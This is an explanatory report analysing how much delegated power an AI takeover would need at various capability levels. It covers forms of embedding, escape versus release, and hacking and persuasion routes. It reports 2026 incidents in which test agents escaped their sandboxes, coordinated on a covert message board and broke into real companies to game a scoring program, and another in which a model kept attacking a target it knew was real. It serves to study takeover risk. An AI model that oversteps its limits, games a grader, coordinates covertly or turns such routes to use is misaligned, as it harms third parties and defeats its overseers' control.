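# How much delegated power an AI takeover would require at different levels of AI capability

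## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain, against human wishes, a position from which humanity cannot remove them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace worries about losing control of machines to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. They describe expert opinion as sharply divided, with some researchers finding such scenarios implausible and others thinking they could result in human extinction.

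Much of the dispute about AI takeover concerns whether AI systems would ever attempt one. This report covers how hard a takeover would be if they did, and especially how much power people would have to give them beforehand. One line of argument holds that the more capable the AI, the less power it must already have to succeed. On this view, a system far more capable than any human could start with almost none, while systems about as capable as people could succeed only if they already ran much of the economy, the infrastructure and the armed forces.

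In one takeover scenario, a single superintelligent system runs in a data centre, where its developers use it for research and let it touch little else. It has no bank account and no robots, and a few dozen staff read what it writes. It finds a flaw in the software around it, copies itself to machines elsewhere, earns money under borrowed names and pays people to build parts whose purpose they do not understand. Some months later it has a weapon that no army can counter, though its developers delegated almost none of the power it used to get there. This is close to what Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, calls the "classic" takeover. Nick Bostrom described the abilities it relies on (hacking, manipulation, making money, inventing weapons) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

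The low-capability end of the claim involves millions of AI systems, each about as good as a competent professional. They keep the books, route freight, maintain the code in banks and power companies, and fly most of the drones. Chief executives and generals act on their advice because it is usually good. Any one system that misbehaved would be offline within the hour, but if they all turned against people at about the same time, there would be few working institutions left to fight back with. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that sheer numbers could make human-level systems a match for civilisation. He does not think this much integration is strictly necessary, which is one reason that end of the claim is contested.

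Real events could combine the two. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that an AI that had gradually gathered power might later find a way to make itself far more capable, and would then start from a much stronger position than the system in the data centre.

The claim matters because it determines which measure would give earlier warning of a takeover. If the systems that could take over are roughly human-level, they need years of adoption first, so the number of firms, power grids and armies that run on AI would rise before the danger did. If a superintelligence needs almost no delegated power, those numbers could look harmless right up to the takeover, and only capability tests would give warning. A government that watched the wrong measure could be wrongly reassured.

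### The terms

Takeover, as defined above, requires AI systems to act. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales reserves the word for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. He excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power for itself, or in which AI makes the world too complicated for people to steer. Takeover need not mean extinction. Karnofsky uses the word "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, but people might also go on living comfortably among machines they could no longer switch off. Bales calls this disenfranchisement, meaning that humans lose all influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A rogue program that controls a few servers until engineers find it does not count as a takeover.

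Capability level means how well AI systems perform the tasks that matter in a struggle for power. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists examples such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and strategy in business, war and politics. Capability level depends on how fast the systems work, how many copies are working, and how good their work is. Bostrom describes a type of superintelligence for each of these: one that does what a human mind does but much faster, one made up of very many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation, and one that is much cleverer than a person.

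A single scale of AI capability is a simplification, and Sotala gives good reason to distrust it because an AI might have the capabilities crucial for a takeover, perhaps in manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare, and be mediocre at everything else. How much skill at biological attack is dangerous also depends on how good the world's biological defences are. A higher capability level here therefore means a greater ability to win conflicts, which could come well before or well after higher exam scores.

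Roughly human-level AI can do about what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, possibly in very many copies. The phrase fixes the quality of one copy and leaves the number open, so a hundred such systems and a hundred million of them sit at very different capability levels. (Copies also need computers to run on, which somebody must have either granted them or lost to them. The two variables in the claim are already a little tangled here.)

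A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. The term covers a wide range of systems, and Carlsmith's essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* distinguishes one that only just qualifies from the product of runaway self-improvement pushed to its near-term limit. Carlsmith is also unsure how much strategic advantage a real superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than people. If that advantage is small, the two ends of the claim differ less than they seem to.

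Embedding is how much AI systems already run functions that carry real power, such as payments, electricity or weapons, or how much people rely on AI for those functions. It is unrelated to the "embeddings" of machine learning, which are lists of numbers that represent words or images.

Required delegation, R(c), is the least embedding at which a takeover attempt by an AI of capability level c would succeed. The claim is that R(c) falls as c rises, from a large value when c is roughly human to nearly zero when c is far above that. Nobody has measured R, and it seems hard to measure without observing a takeover, so we can learn about the curve's shape only from argument and from partial evidence about the factors that determine R.

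"Would succeed" also leaves the probability of success unspecified. Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" when an attempt would very likely succeed, not when it merely has a non-trivial chance. R is larger for an AI that would attempt a takeover only if it were nearly certain to succeed than for one that would accept a one-in-ten chance. An estimate of R is therefore incomplete without the probability of success it assumes.

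### How much of an advantage counts as winning

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead over everyone else, in technology and in other respects, that is large enough to allow "complete world domination". Whether a lead is large enough depends on the opposition. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might no longer be enough today. The amount of delegated power an AI would need to take over also depends on the opposition. Carlsmith expects the first superintelligent system to arrive in a world different from today's, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already have been at work for a while, some of them on cybersecurity and on monitoring their successors. The better they had done that work, the more delegated power the new system would need.

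Sotala proposed a weaker notion, the major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He calls an event catastrophic if it does serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and causes ten million or more deaths. He proposed the weaker notion because an AI could act too early, fail to take over and still kill hundreds of millions of people. The damage might also weaken institutions so much that the next out-of-control system did even more harm.

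The claim is about a decisive strategic advantage. It fails for a major strategic advantage when the AI is only at human level, and Sotala himself gives the counterexample. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. A human-level AI with that authority would have a major strategic advantage without running anything else, such as firms or a power grid. It would probably not be able to take over, though, because it would also have to survive the war, keep its hardware supplied and hold off the survivors, which would require much more than control of the arsenal.

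The distinction also makes the human-level end harder to defend. In Sotala's own table of scenarios, the "classic" escape by a single system brings a decisive advantage, while the gradual scenario, in which companies and governments hand function after function to many AIs, brings only a major advantage. Defenders need a further argument to show that those AIs would reach a position from which they could not be removed.

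### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They call it active when AI systems undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or resisting shutdown. They call it passive when people broadly adopt AI, come to depend on it for decisions and important social functions, and stop deciding for themselves.

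The claim is about active loss of control, in which AI systems use their position against the people who gave it to them. With human-level AI, this is easy to confuse with passive loss of control, because both begin with widespread adoption. Sotala's gradual scenario could be read either way for most of its length, since AI systems slowly come to make all the decisions and people accept the known risk because the systems are profitable. It would become a takeover only when the systems turned against those people. Passive loss of control consists of delegation carried far enough, so it makes little sense to ask how much delegation it requires or whether a cleverer AI could manage with less.

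### What the argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues name three factors that would all have to be present for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the systems an opportunity. The claim is about how capabilities trade off against the environment. It describes what AI systems could do, assuming that they have the propensity to attempt a takeover and that, where there are many of them, they could coordinate.

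Karnofsky does the same openly, asking his readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity, and then working out what would follow. Bales also assumes the motive for the sake of argument, although his own guess is that AI will not seek power insatiably. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, criticizes one of the main reasons for expecting that motive, a group of mathematical results meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power. He argues that the leading results face five challenges. If he is right, there is less reason to expect a takeover attempt, but an attempt would still require the same things.

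The list of prerequisites in Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* shows most clearly how much the assumption covers. It sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. One group is about agency. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and its behaviour in the case at hand must come from planning (a language model may be able to write a good plan without planning its own output). It must also stick to the plan it chose, and the plans it considers must include some that lead to takeover. Another group is about motivation. The AI must care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to happen and then help bring that outcome about. An AI with five minutes to fetch a coffee, for example, gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

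The remaining conditions are about incentives. Carlsmith's later essay has an employee who wonders whether to hack into her company's payment system, and five things would bear on her choice:

- how content she is with her job as it stands
- how much she wants the money
- how much she dislikes stealing
- how bad it would be to get caught
- how likely she is to get away with it

The same five apply to an AI weighing a takeover. Required delegation directly affects the last, the chance of success. The claim does not cover the other four, or agency and motivation.

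Questions about motive can't be set aside very neatly. Carlsmith's main objection to the classic argument for AI risk is how heavily it relies on takeover being extremely easy. When an AI is almost certain to succeed and has many ways to do so, it has little reason to fear failure and can probably avoid any method it is averse to, so even a faint preference for having taken over is enough to motivate it. When success is doubtful, the risk of failure and those aversions matter again. Assuming the motive is therefore a small assumption for a superintelligence, but a much larger one for human-level systems that are only just embedded enough to stand a chance.

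Coordination is a bigger assumption. A single superintelligent system can do without allies, but human-level systems would have to turn against their operators at about the same time, which is called correlated defection. Carlsmith writes that this would require explaining why all of the relevant systems are misaligned rather than just one, how they coordinate, and why they would agree to share power with AIs that have different goals instead of making a deal with some group of humans. Copies of one model are likely to share goals, which helps, but Carlsmith does not treat even that as guaranteed, because each copy might want power for itself. If the systems went rogue independently over a long period, people would have a chance to catch one before the next began. Anyone who finds correlated defection implausible has reason to think that human-level systems would need more embedding than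 the claim allows, or that no amount would be enough.

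## What counts as embedding

"More embedding" can mean several things. A power company might use AI to write its customer newsletter, to recommend which lines to take out of service, or to open the breakers itself. A survey that asked whether the company uses AI would get the same answer each time. Embedding has at least five parts, and any of them can rise while the others stay where they are:

- breadth, or how many functions AI systems carry out or help with
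- authority, or whether the AI acts or only advises, and how easily a person can stop it
- physical reach, or whether the AI controls robots, weapons, plants or grids
- concentration, or how many functions run on the same model or on models from the same developer
- dependence, or what it would cost to do without the AI

All five describe power that people have given to AI systems or have come to rely on them to exercise. Anything an AI could gain by hacking a computer or persuading someone is acquired access, which depends mostly on the AI's capability.

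### The five parts

Breadth is the easiest part of embedding to count. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents, meaning AI systems that can take actions as well as produce text. A tool lets an agent do a specific thing, such as search a database, send an email or edit a file. The catalogue covers tools built on the Model Context Protocol, currently the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools, and for 90% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads count installations and are a weak measure of how often a tool is used. They also overrepresent developers. On a platform that counts uses, the IT share was about 80%. By either measure, agents were still working mostly in IT.

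Over the same sixteen months, tools for changing things, rather than reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. So agents can gain the means to act without spreading far beyond software.

Having the means to act is different from having the authority to act. Stein separates an agent's action space, which its tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how somebody has configured it. With the same tools, a coding agent can ask permission at every step or complete a long task from a single instruction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action unless they change the setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often,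 in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have stopped approving each action in advance and instead watch the agent and step in.

Sotala reports that the US military wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and intervenes if something goes wrong. Some missile defence systems already gave the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a real decision. An AI can have at least four grades of authority: it can advise, act once somebody approves, act unless somebody objects, or act with nobody watching. When events move too fast for anyone to object, an AI with the third grade effectively has the fourth, even if nobody decided to grant it.

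An AI agent can have physical reach without much authority. Anthropic had its model Claude rate 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and only 2.9 for autonomy, which suggests a person was giving fairly explicit instructions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. The ratings are rough, since Claude was rating its own traffic and Anthropic could not tell whether the actions were real or simulated.

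Across the whole sample, 73% of calls appeared to have a human involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are probably reassuring for most of the traffic, but 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls. "Irreversible" also covers an email to a customer as well as anything worse, so the figure is almost no guide to physical reach. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex.

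Concentration matters because it affects the risk of correlated defection. Stein points out that many agents run on the same language model, so a flaw in that model's alignment reaches every agent built on it. If those agents could act in high-stakes settings around the world, a single bad update could cause correlated failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

Concentration can also be hard to see from outside. The tools in Stein's catalogue come in 19,388 packages from many publishers. About 28% of the packages show signs that an AI coding assistant helped write them, and in 69% of those cases the assistant was Claude Code. (Stein's method detects only assistants that label their work, so it probably overstates their share.) Thousands of apparently independent publishers thus used the same assistant. This doesn't imply that the tools are unsafe, but a count of publishers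 would badly overstate how independent the tools are.

Dependence and authority are easy to confuse because both tend to grow with use. Suppose a grid operator's engineers make every decision themselves but have relied on an AI's demand forecasts for ten years. The AI has no authority, but losing it would be very expensive. An investment fund that lets an AI trade a tenth of its money has given the AI authority, but could go back to human traders next week. In Sotala's gradual scenario, dependence helps keep people from changing course, because by then they have built too much around the AIs. It is also an obstacle to switching the systems off.

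### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research offer a way to describe some of this. They argue that researchers do not yet agree on which capabilities would let an AI escape human control, or on how much of each it would need. They therefore recommend that governments and companies work on an AI system's surroundings, which people can change today, and they divide these into three parts.

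A deployment context combines an environment and a use case. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the same army select targets share an environment, but only the second has a high-stakes deployment context. Stix and colleagues call a deployment context high-stakes only if a malfunction would have severe effects and would be likely to spread because of complexity or lack of time. Their initial list has critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

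An AI's affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A connection to an email server is one example. Another is the ability to create cloud computing accounts and manage their credentials, which would let an AI allocate computing resources to itself or widen its own privileges.

Permissions are the actions that people have authorised the AI to take with its affordances. An AI may be able to read posts on a social media site but lack permission to publish there. It also couldn't publish if it had permission but no connection to the site. Some permissions remove almost all oversight. For example, an AI with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without the user's knowledge.

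Stix and colleagues work through the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. Its proposed affordances are the mail system, the calendar, the internet and the user's files. Its proposed permissions are to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. Stix and colleagues first remove whatever the job does not strictly need, which rules out internet access and deletion (archiving a message works just as well). They then narrow what remains. The assistant could see only one folder of files and only the busy times on the calendar, and it could need the user's approval before sending anything. Finally, they would review the arrangement if a more capable model replaced the old one or if the inbox began to hold more confidential material.

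Switching to a more capable model would change the risk even if the permissions stayed the same. Stix and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. A list of permissions measures delegated access, but it becomes a worse guide to an AI's total power as the AI becomes more capable.

The three components map unevenly onto the five parts of embedding. Permissions correspond closely to authority. Affordances include physical reach, when the resource is a robot or a valve, but also much that isn't physical. Deployment context gives breadth if the contexts are counted, and it also shows how much each one matters. How much a context matters depends as much on the use case as on the environment. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, so listing "AI in healthcare" as a high-stakes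 function would be misleading.

Stix and colleagues' framework has no clear counterpart to concentration or dependence, which is reasonable because it is meant for deciding about one deployment at a time. Stix and colleagues do ask deployers to consider how a failure might cascade through connected systems, which comes close to concentration. But two hospitals can run the same model without being connected, and both deployments could fail at the same time even if each had passed a careful review of its context, affordances and permissions.

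### Hard cases

Four cases put pressure on the idea that embedding is a single quantity. The ratings below are judgements about hypothetical systems.

| Case | Breadth | Authority | Physical reach | Concentration | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An adviser whose advice nobody dares refuse | one firm | none on paper, a lot in practice | whatever the firm has | one model | high |
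| An AI in charge of a nuclear arsenal | one function | complete | enormous | one model | low |
| A payment system that follows fixed rules | one function, at huge volume | none | none | one system | very high |
| A thousand unrelated models, each running a firm | a thousand firms | complete | varies | very low | high |

In Sotala's adviser example, an AI officially does nothing but advise a corporation, its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. He calls such an AI confined but effectively in control. People might stop checking its advice because they lack the time, confidence or intelligence, and once it has a good reputation, acting on its recommendations automatically could become normal. They might also defer to it to avoid blame. Sotala cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedure to the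 letter so that nobody can hold them responsible for mistakes, and following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better.

He also gives a military example. Some robots detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers have come to trust the robot, they are in a sense already carrying out its orders, and arming it would only remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger.

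A list of permissions would show none of this, because the adviser has permission only to give advice. So authority has to include what people do with the advice, and by that test the adviser is deeply embedded in its firm. But people who accept every ordinary recommendation might still refuse an extraordinary one. A board that has followed an AI's pricing advice for ten years would presumably question a recommendation to buy a fleet of armed drones. The AI's practical authority covers recommendations that resemble its usual advice, plus any it could work up to in small steps.

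Sotala's scenario for this case moves in small steps. A strategy adviser at Google nudges the company towards increasingly questionable actions that add to its power, until society can no longer stop it. But the adviser also writes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages other people's AI projects. This goes well beyond advising, so the scenario is weaker evidence about pure advisers than it first appears.

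It would be hard to measure how much practical authority an AI adviser has. If staff overrule it 1% of the time, that could mean its advice is excellent or that they rarely check it. To find out, a firm would have to insert some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many its staff caught.

Sotala uses control of a nuclear arsenal as an example of how an AI could cause a catastrophe without superhuman intelligence. This kind of embedding has almost no breadth, yet it would give an AI more power than running the newsletters of every company in the world. Stix and colleagues treat direct control of nuclear weapons as a deployment to reject regardless of its benefits or safeguards. Their rule would not cover an AI that only advises officers. But if the officers would launch because the AI told them missiles were on the way, it would have part of the same power without permission to launch.

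The payment system does not count as embedding, even if billions pass through it every day and the country would stop without it. A program that only follows fixed rules makes no choices, so it has no power it could turn against anyone. It can still do damage, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. Sotala mentions this case to show that companies will trust machines with large sums despite the danger, but the loss came from a malfunction, not from software using power it had been given.

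Whoever can change the rules of such a system has power over it. If an AI maintains the code, it is embedded in payments, and the volume of payments matters a great deal. Even a little discretion can give an AI a lot of power, since one that may only hold suspicious payments for review could hold all of them. This is a reason for caution about Stein's count of tool packages that can execute payments, which grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The count shows that agents are getting access to money but doesn't measure how much they decide about it, though Stein also sorted the packages by level of autonomy.

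The thousand firms score high on breadth and authority. If one model ran them all, it could use all thousand at once. If a thousand unrelated models ran them, any one that acted against its owners would face 999 others still working as intended, some of them perhaps for the police. It seems better to count this concentration as part of embedding, though one could argue that it belongs under coordination, since it affects whether the firms could act together. People can record in advance which model runs which firm, but not whether different models would cooperate.

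Different names are also not enough to make AI systems "unrelated", because two products from different companies may be versions of the same underlying model. Stein notes that the actions of AI agents tend to be more correlated than those of the people they replace, partly because the agents are trained similarly. A thousand models trained on similar text by similar methods would be less independent than a thousand human managers, though how much less is unknown.

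### What a measure would need to record

Required delegation, R(c), is the least embedding at which a takeover attempt would succeed, but because embedding has five parts, there may be no single least amount. Let e = (breadth, authority, physical reach, concentration, dependence) list the level of each part, and let W(c) be the set of all such lists at which an attempt would succeed. R(c) is then the lower edge of W(c), the combinations in which no part could be lower without the attempt failing. One such combination might have modest breadth and control of many weapons, and another might have almost no weapons and control of most of the economy. Saying that R falls as capability rises then means that W grows. Any combination that is enough for a weaker AI is also enough for a stronger one, and some smaller combinations become enough as well.

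Running everything on one model makes it easier for the copies to act together, but it also lets a single developer withdraw the model from everyone at once. The best arrangement for an AI might therefore be less than complete concentration, and how much less would depend on how disruptive withdrawal would be.

The most common measure of AI adoption is the share of firms that use AI. It measures only breadth, and crudely, because a firm that uses a chatbot to tidy its emails counts the same as a firm that an AI runs. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to separate the use of language models from the use of agents, which can act. Counting tool downloads avoids that problem but doesn't always show what agents use the tools for. Tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, and a browser can serve almost any function.

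A better measure would take the function as its unit, so that clearing payments or balancing a power grid would each have an entry. For each function it would record:

- what the function controls, including any machinery or weapons, and whether its effects can be undone
- which of the four grades of authority the AI has on paper
- how often people overrule it, and how many planted errors they catch
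- which underlying model it runs on, who can update that model, and which other functions share it
- how long people could keep the function going without it, and when they last tried

This definition leaves open whether economic functions, such as payments and freight, count for more than coercive ones, such as armies and police. The answer determines which functions to measure and how much weight to give each.

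Some of the entries could be at least partly filled in now. For finance, Stein proposes tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated those transactions are in particular market segments or time windows, and how correlated they are. Some regulators already monitor how much critical organisations depend on a few large language models. Private deployments would be harder to cover, since Stein could count only public tools, and Anthropic could see only its own customers' traffic, not any human review those customers did afterwards. The last item on the list is the least likely to be in anyone's data, because a regulator would have to ask a bank to run for a day without its agents to measure it.

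## How capability can replace power that was never delegated

Even a complete register of the functions that AI systems perform would miss some of their power. Suppose a company gives an AI agent £10,000 to spend on advertising, which is delegated access. If the agent also gets hold of the finance director's password and moves another £10,000 into an account it controls, the second sum is acquired access, and it buys just as much as the first. This substitution creates the trade-off between capability and delegation. A weak system could take over only if people gave it everything it needed, but a more capable one could acquire some of that itself.

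Acquired access is usually less secure than delegated access. Cancelling the official budget would disrupt the company's marketing, but the company doesn't depend on the stolen money and would cut off access to it as soon as somebody noticed. An AI that relies on acquired access has to keep it hidden or use it quickly, and either takes skill that an AI with an official budget doesn't need.

It can be hard to separate access an AI was given from access it gained through its own capability. In 2026, AI agents under test at three organisations got onto the internet and attacked real targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents an internet connection. Anthropic's agents had one through an unnoticed misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents broke through the company's controls on outside connections. Only OpenAI's agents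 needed much skill to get online, so an operator's carelessness can make up for a good deal of missing capability.

Sotala makes a related distinction between AIs that escape and AIs that people set free. An AI whose developers want to confine it has to gather resources under constant supervision or while on the run, and both are hard. But people might release an AI, or put it in charge of a corporation, for profit, for criminal purposes, on ethical grounds, because they are confident it is safe, or because they are desperate (for example, close to death). Such an AI would not need to be good at escaping.

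### Crucial capabilities

Sotala calls the abilities that a takeover requires "crucial capabilities", and an AI could have them while being mediocre at everything else. He argues that an AI has to be superhuman only on the dimensions that matter, in reply to critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence has many dimensions. He suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at a given skill to pose a danger of a given seriousness. The answer also depends on the AI's other skills, because a system that is fairly good at both hacking and fraud might be as dangerous as one that is brilliant at hacking alone.

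Present AI has uneven capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Poor error recovery would be a serious obstacle to a takeover, while poor counting would hardly matter, but a single capability score would average the two.

How much skill at biological attack is dangerous depends on the world's defences, as Sotala points out, and the same is true of hacking, fraud and persuasion. If companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, an attacker needs more skill. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, notes that defenders had already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. The amount of delegated power an AI would need for a takeover can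 therefore rise as defences improve, even if its abilities stay the same, and fall if people let their defences lapse.

### Breaking into computer systems

To break into a well-run organisation, an AI must find flaws, combine several, move from one machine to the next and stay unnoticed throughout. Defenders can fix flaws quickly, divide a network so that one breach doesn't open all of it, watch for unusual activity and disconnect machines. Some of the most dangerous equipment may not be on any network.

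The newest results come from September 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successes involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

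AISI tests longer operations on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In the May 2026 results, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

If an agent got each of the 32 steps right 95% of the time and could never recover from a mistake, it would finish only 0.95³², or about 19%, of its attempts. To finish 60%, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step. Real agents can try again after a failed step, so their success rate per step is probably lower. Still, the result suggests that the best models had become better at recovering from errors than Bengio and colleagues' February description implied.

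Results are similar on exercises that test one skill at a time. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In February AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human expert time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, solving nearly all of the longest tasks, which would take an expert up to 12 hours. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it can't tell whether the two models are a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

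The ranges are easier than real networks in ways that matter a lot for takeover. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could have got in. AISI also notes that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off alerts. But AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and it thinks performance would probably still improve with a higher limit.

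Developers can restrict who uses their strongest hacking models, but probably not for long enough to matter much, because open-weight models catch up within months. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch off the downloaded copies. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

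### Break-ins at real organisations

The largest unauthorised break-in by AI agents so far happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and their permission to use it also let them leave messages for one another. They also found flaws that let them reach the internet.

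Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. The counts are approximate because there was so much material that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

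OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also had the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models or datasets. Other agents attacked OpenAI itself, and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

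The agents were only looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. Many of them had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents believed that the program would check how they had found their answers, but it didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

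OpenAI had several chances to stop this sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, and they decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its part on 21 July. It later delayed some of its training runs.

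The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once. But the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the tests. The agents had acquired a way to communicate, an internet connection and control over parts of two companies' systems, but they still depended on delegated computing power.

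The most surprising part of the episode is that hundreds of AI systems acted together without any instruction to, as the correlated defection in Section 1 requires. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all the task assignments on the board while it was active. But the agents got in each other's way, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. The agents mostly ran on one model and had nearly the same problem to solve, which makes cooperation much easier than it would be among AIs with different jobs and goals.

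OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four separate runs it took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, and it carried on after recognising that the company was real.
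- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the package registry's own security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 went on to reach more of that company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the four cases involved seven runs, in each of which a single agent worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours. The assessment also reports that when Anthropic reran the internal model's case from intermediate points, the model usually continued the attack, which makes its original decision to stop less reassuring.

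These break-ins took much less skill than the one at Hugging Face, because the models used basic techniques against poorly protected systems. Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third. What an AI can acquire depends on the weakest target that is useful to it, and many targets are weak.

These incidents are limited evidence. The tests told the agents to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards used on their public versions. Anthropic found that one of its newer sets of safeguards would have blocked the three main cases. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, though many of the transcripts came from work that had nothing to do with hacking. Nothing the agents were listed as reaching would let them run a government, a power grid or an army.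 In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators still calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That seems a reasonable worry about the trend, even though the agents gained very little power.

### Persuading and hiring people

An AI that persuades someone to help it gains the use of that person's hands, keys and legal standing. It has to work out what a stranger wants, keep a false identity consistent for as long as necessary, and get the person to act as well as agree. Identity checks, rules that require a second signature and suspicious colleagues all make this harder. Recruiting more people also makes it harder, because any of them might go to the police. Hiring takes less persuasion, since people often do ordinary jobs for strangers, but the AI needs money and has to hide what the job is for.

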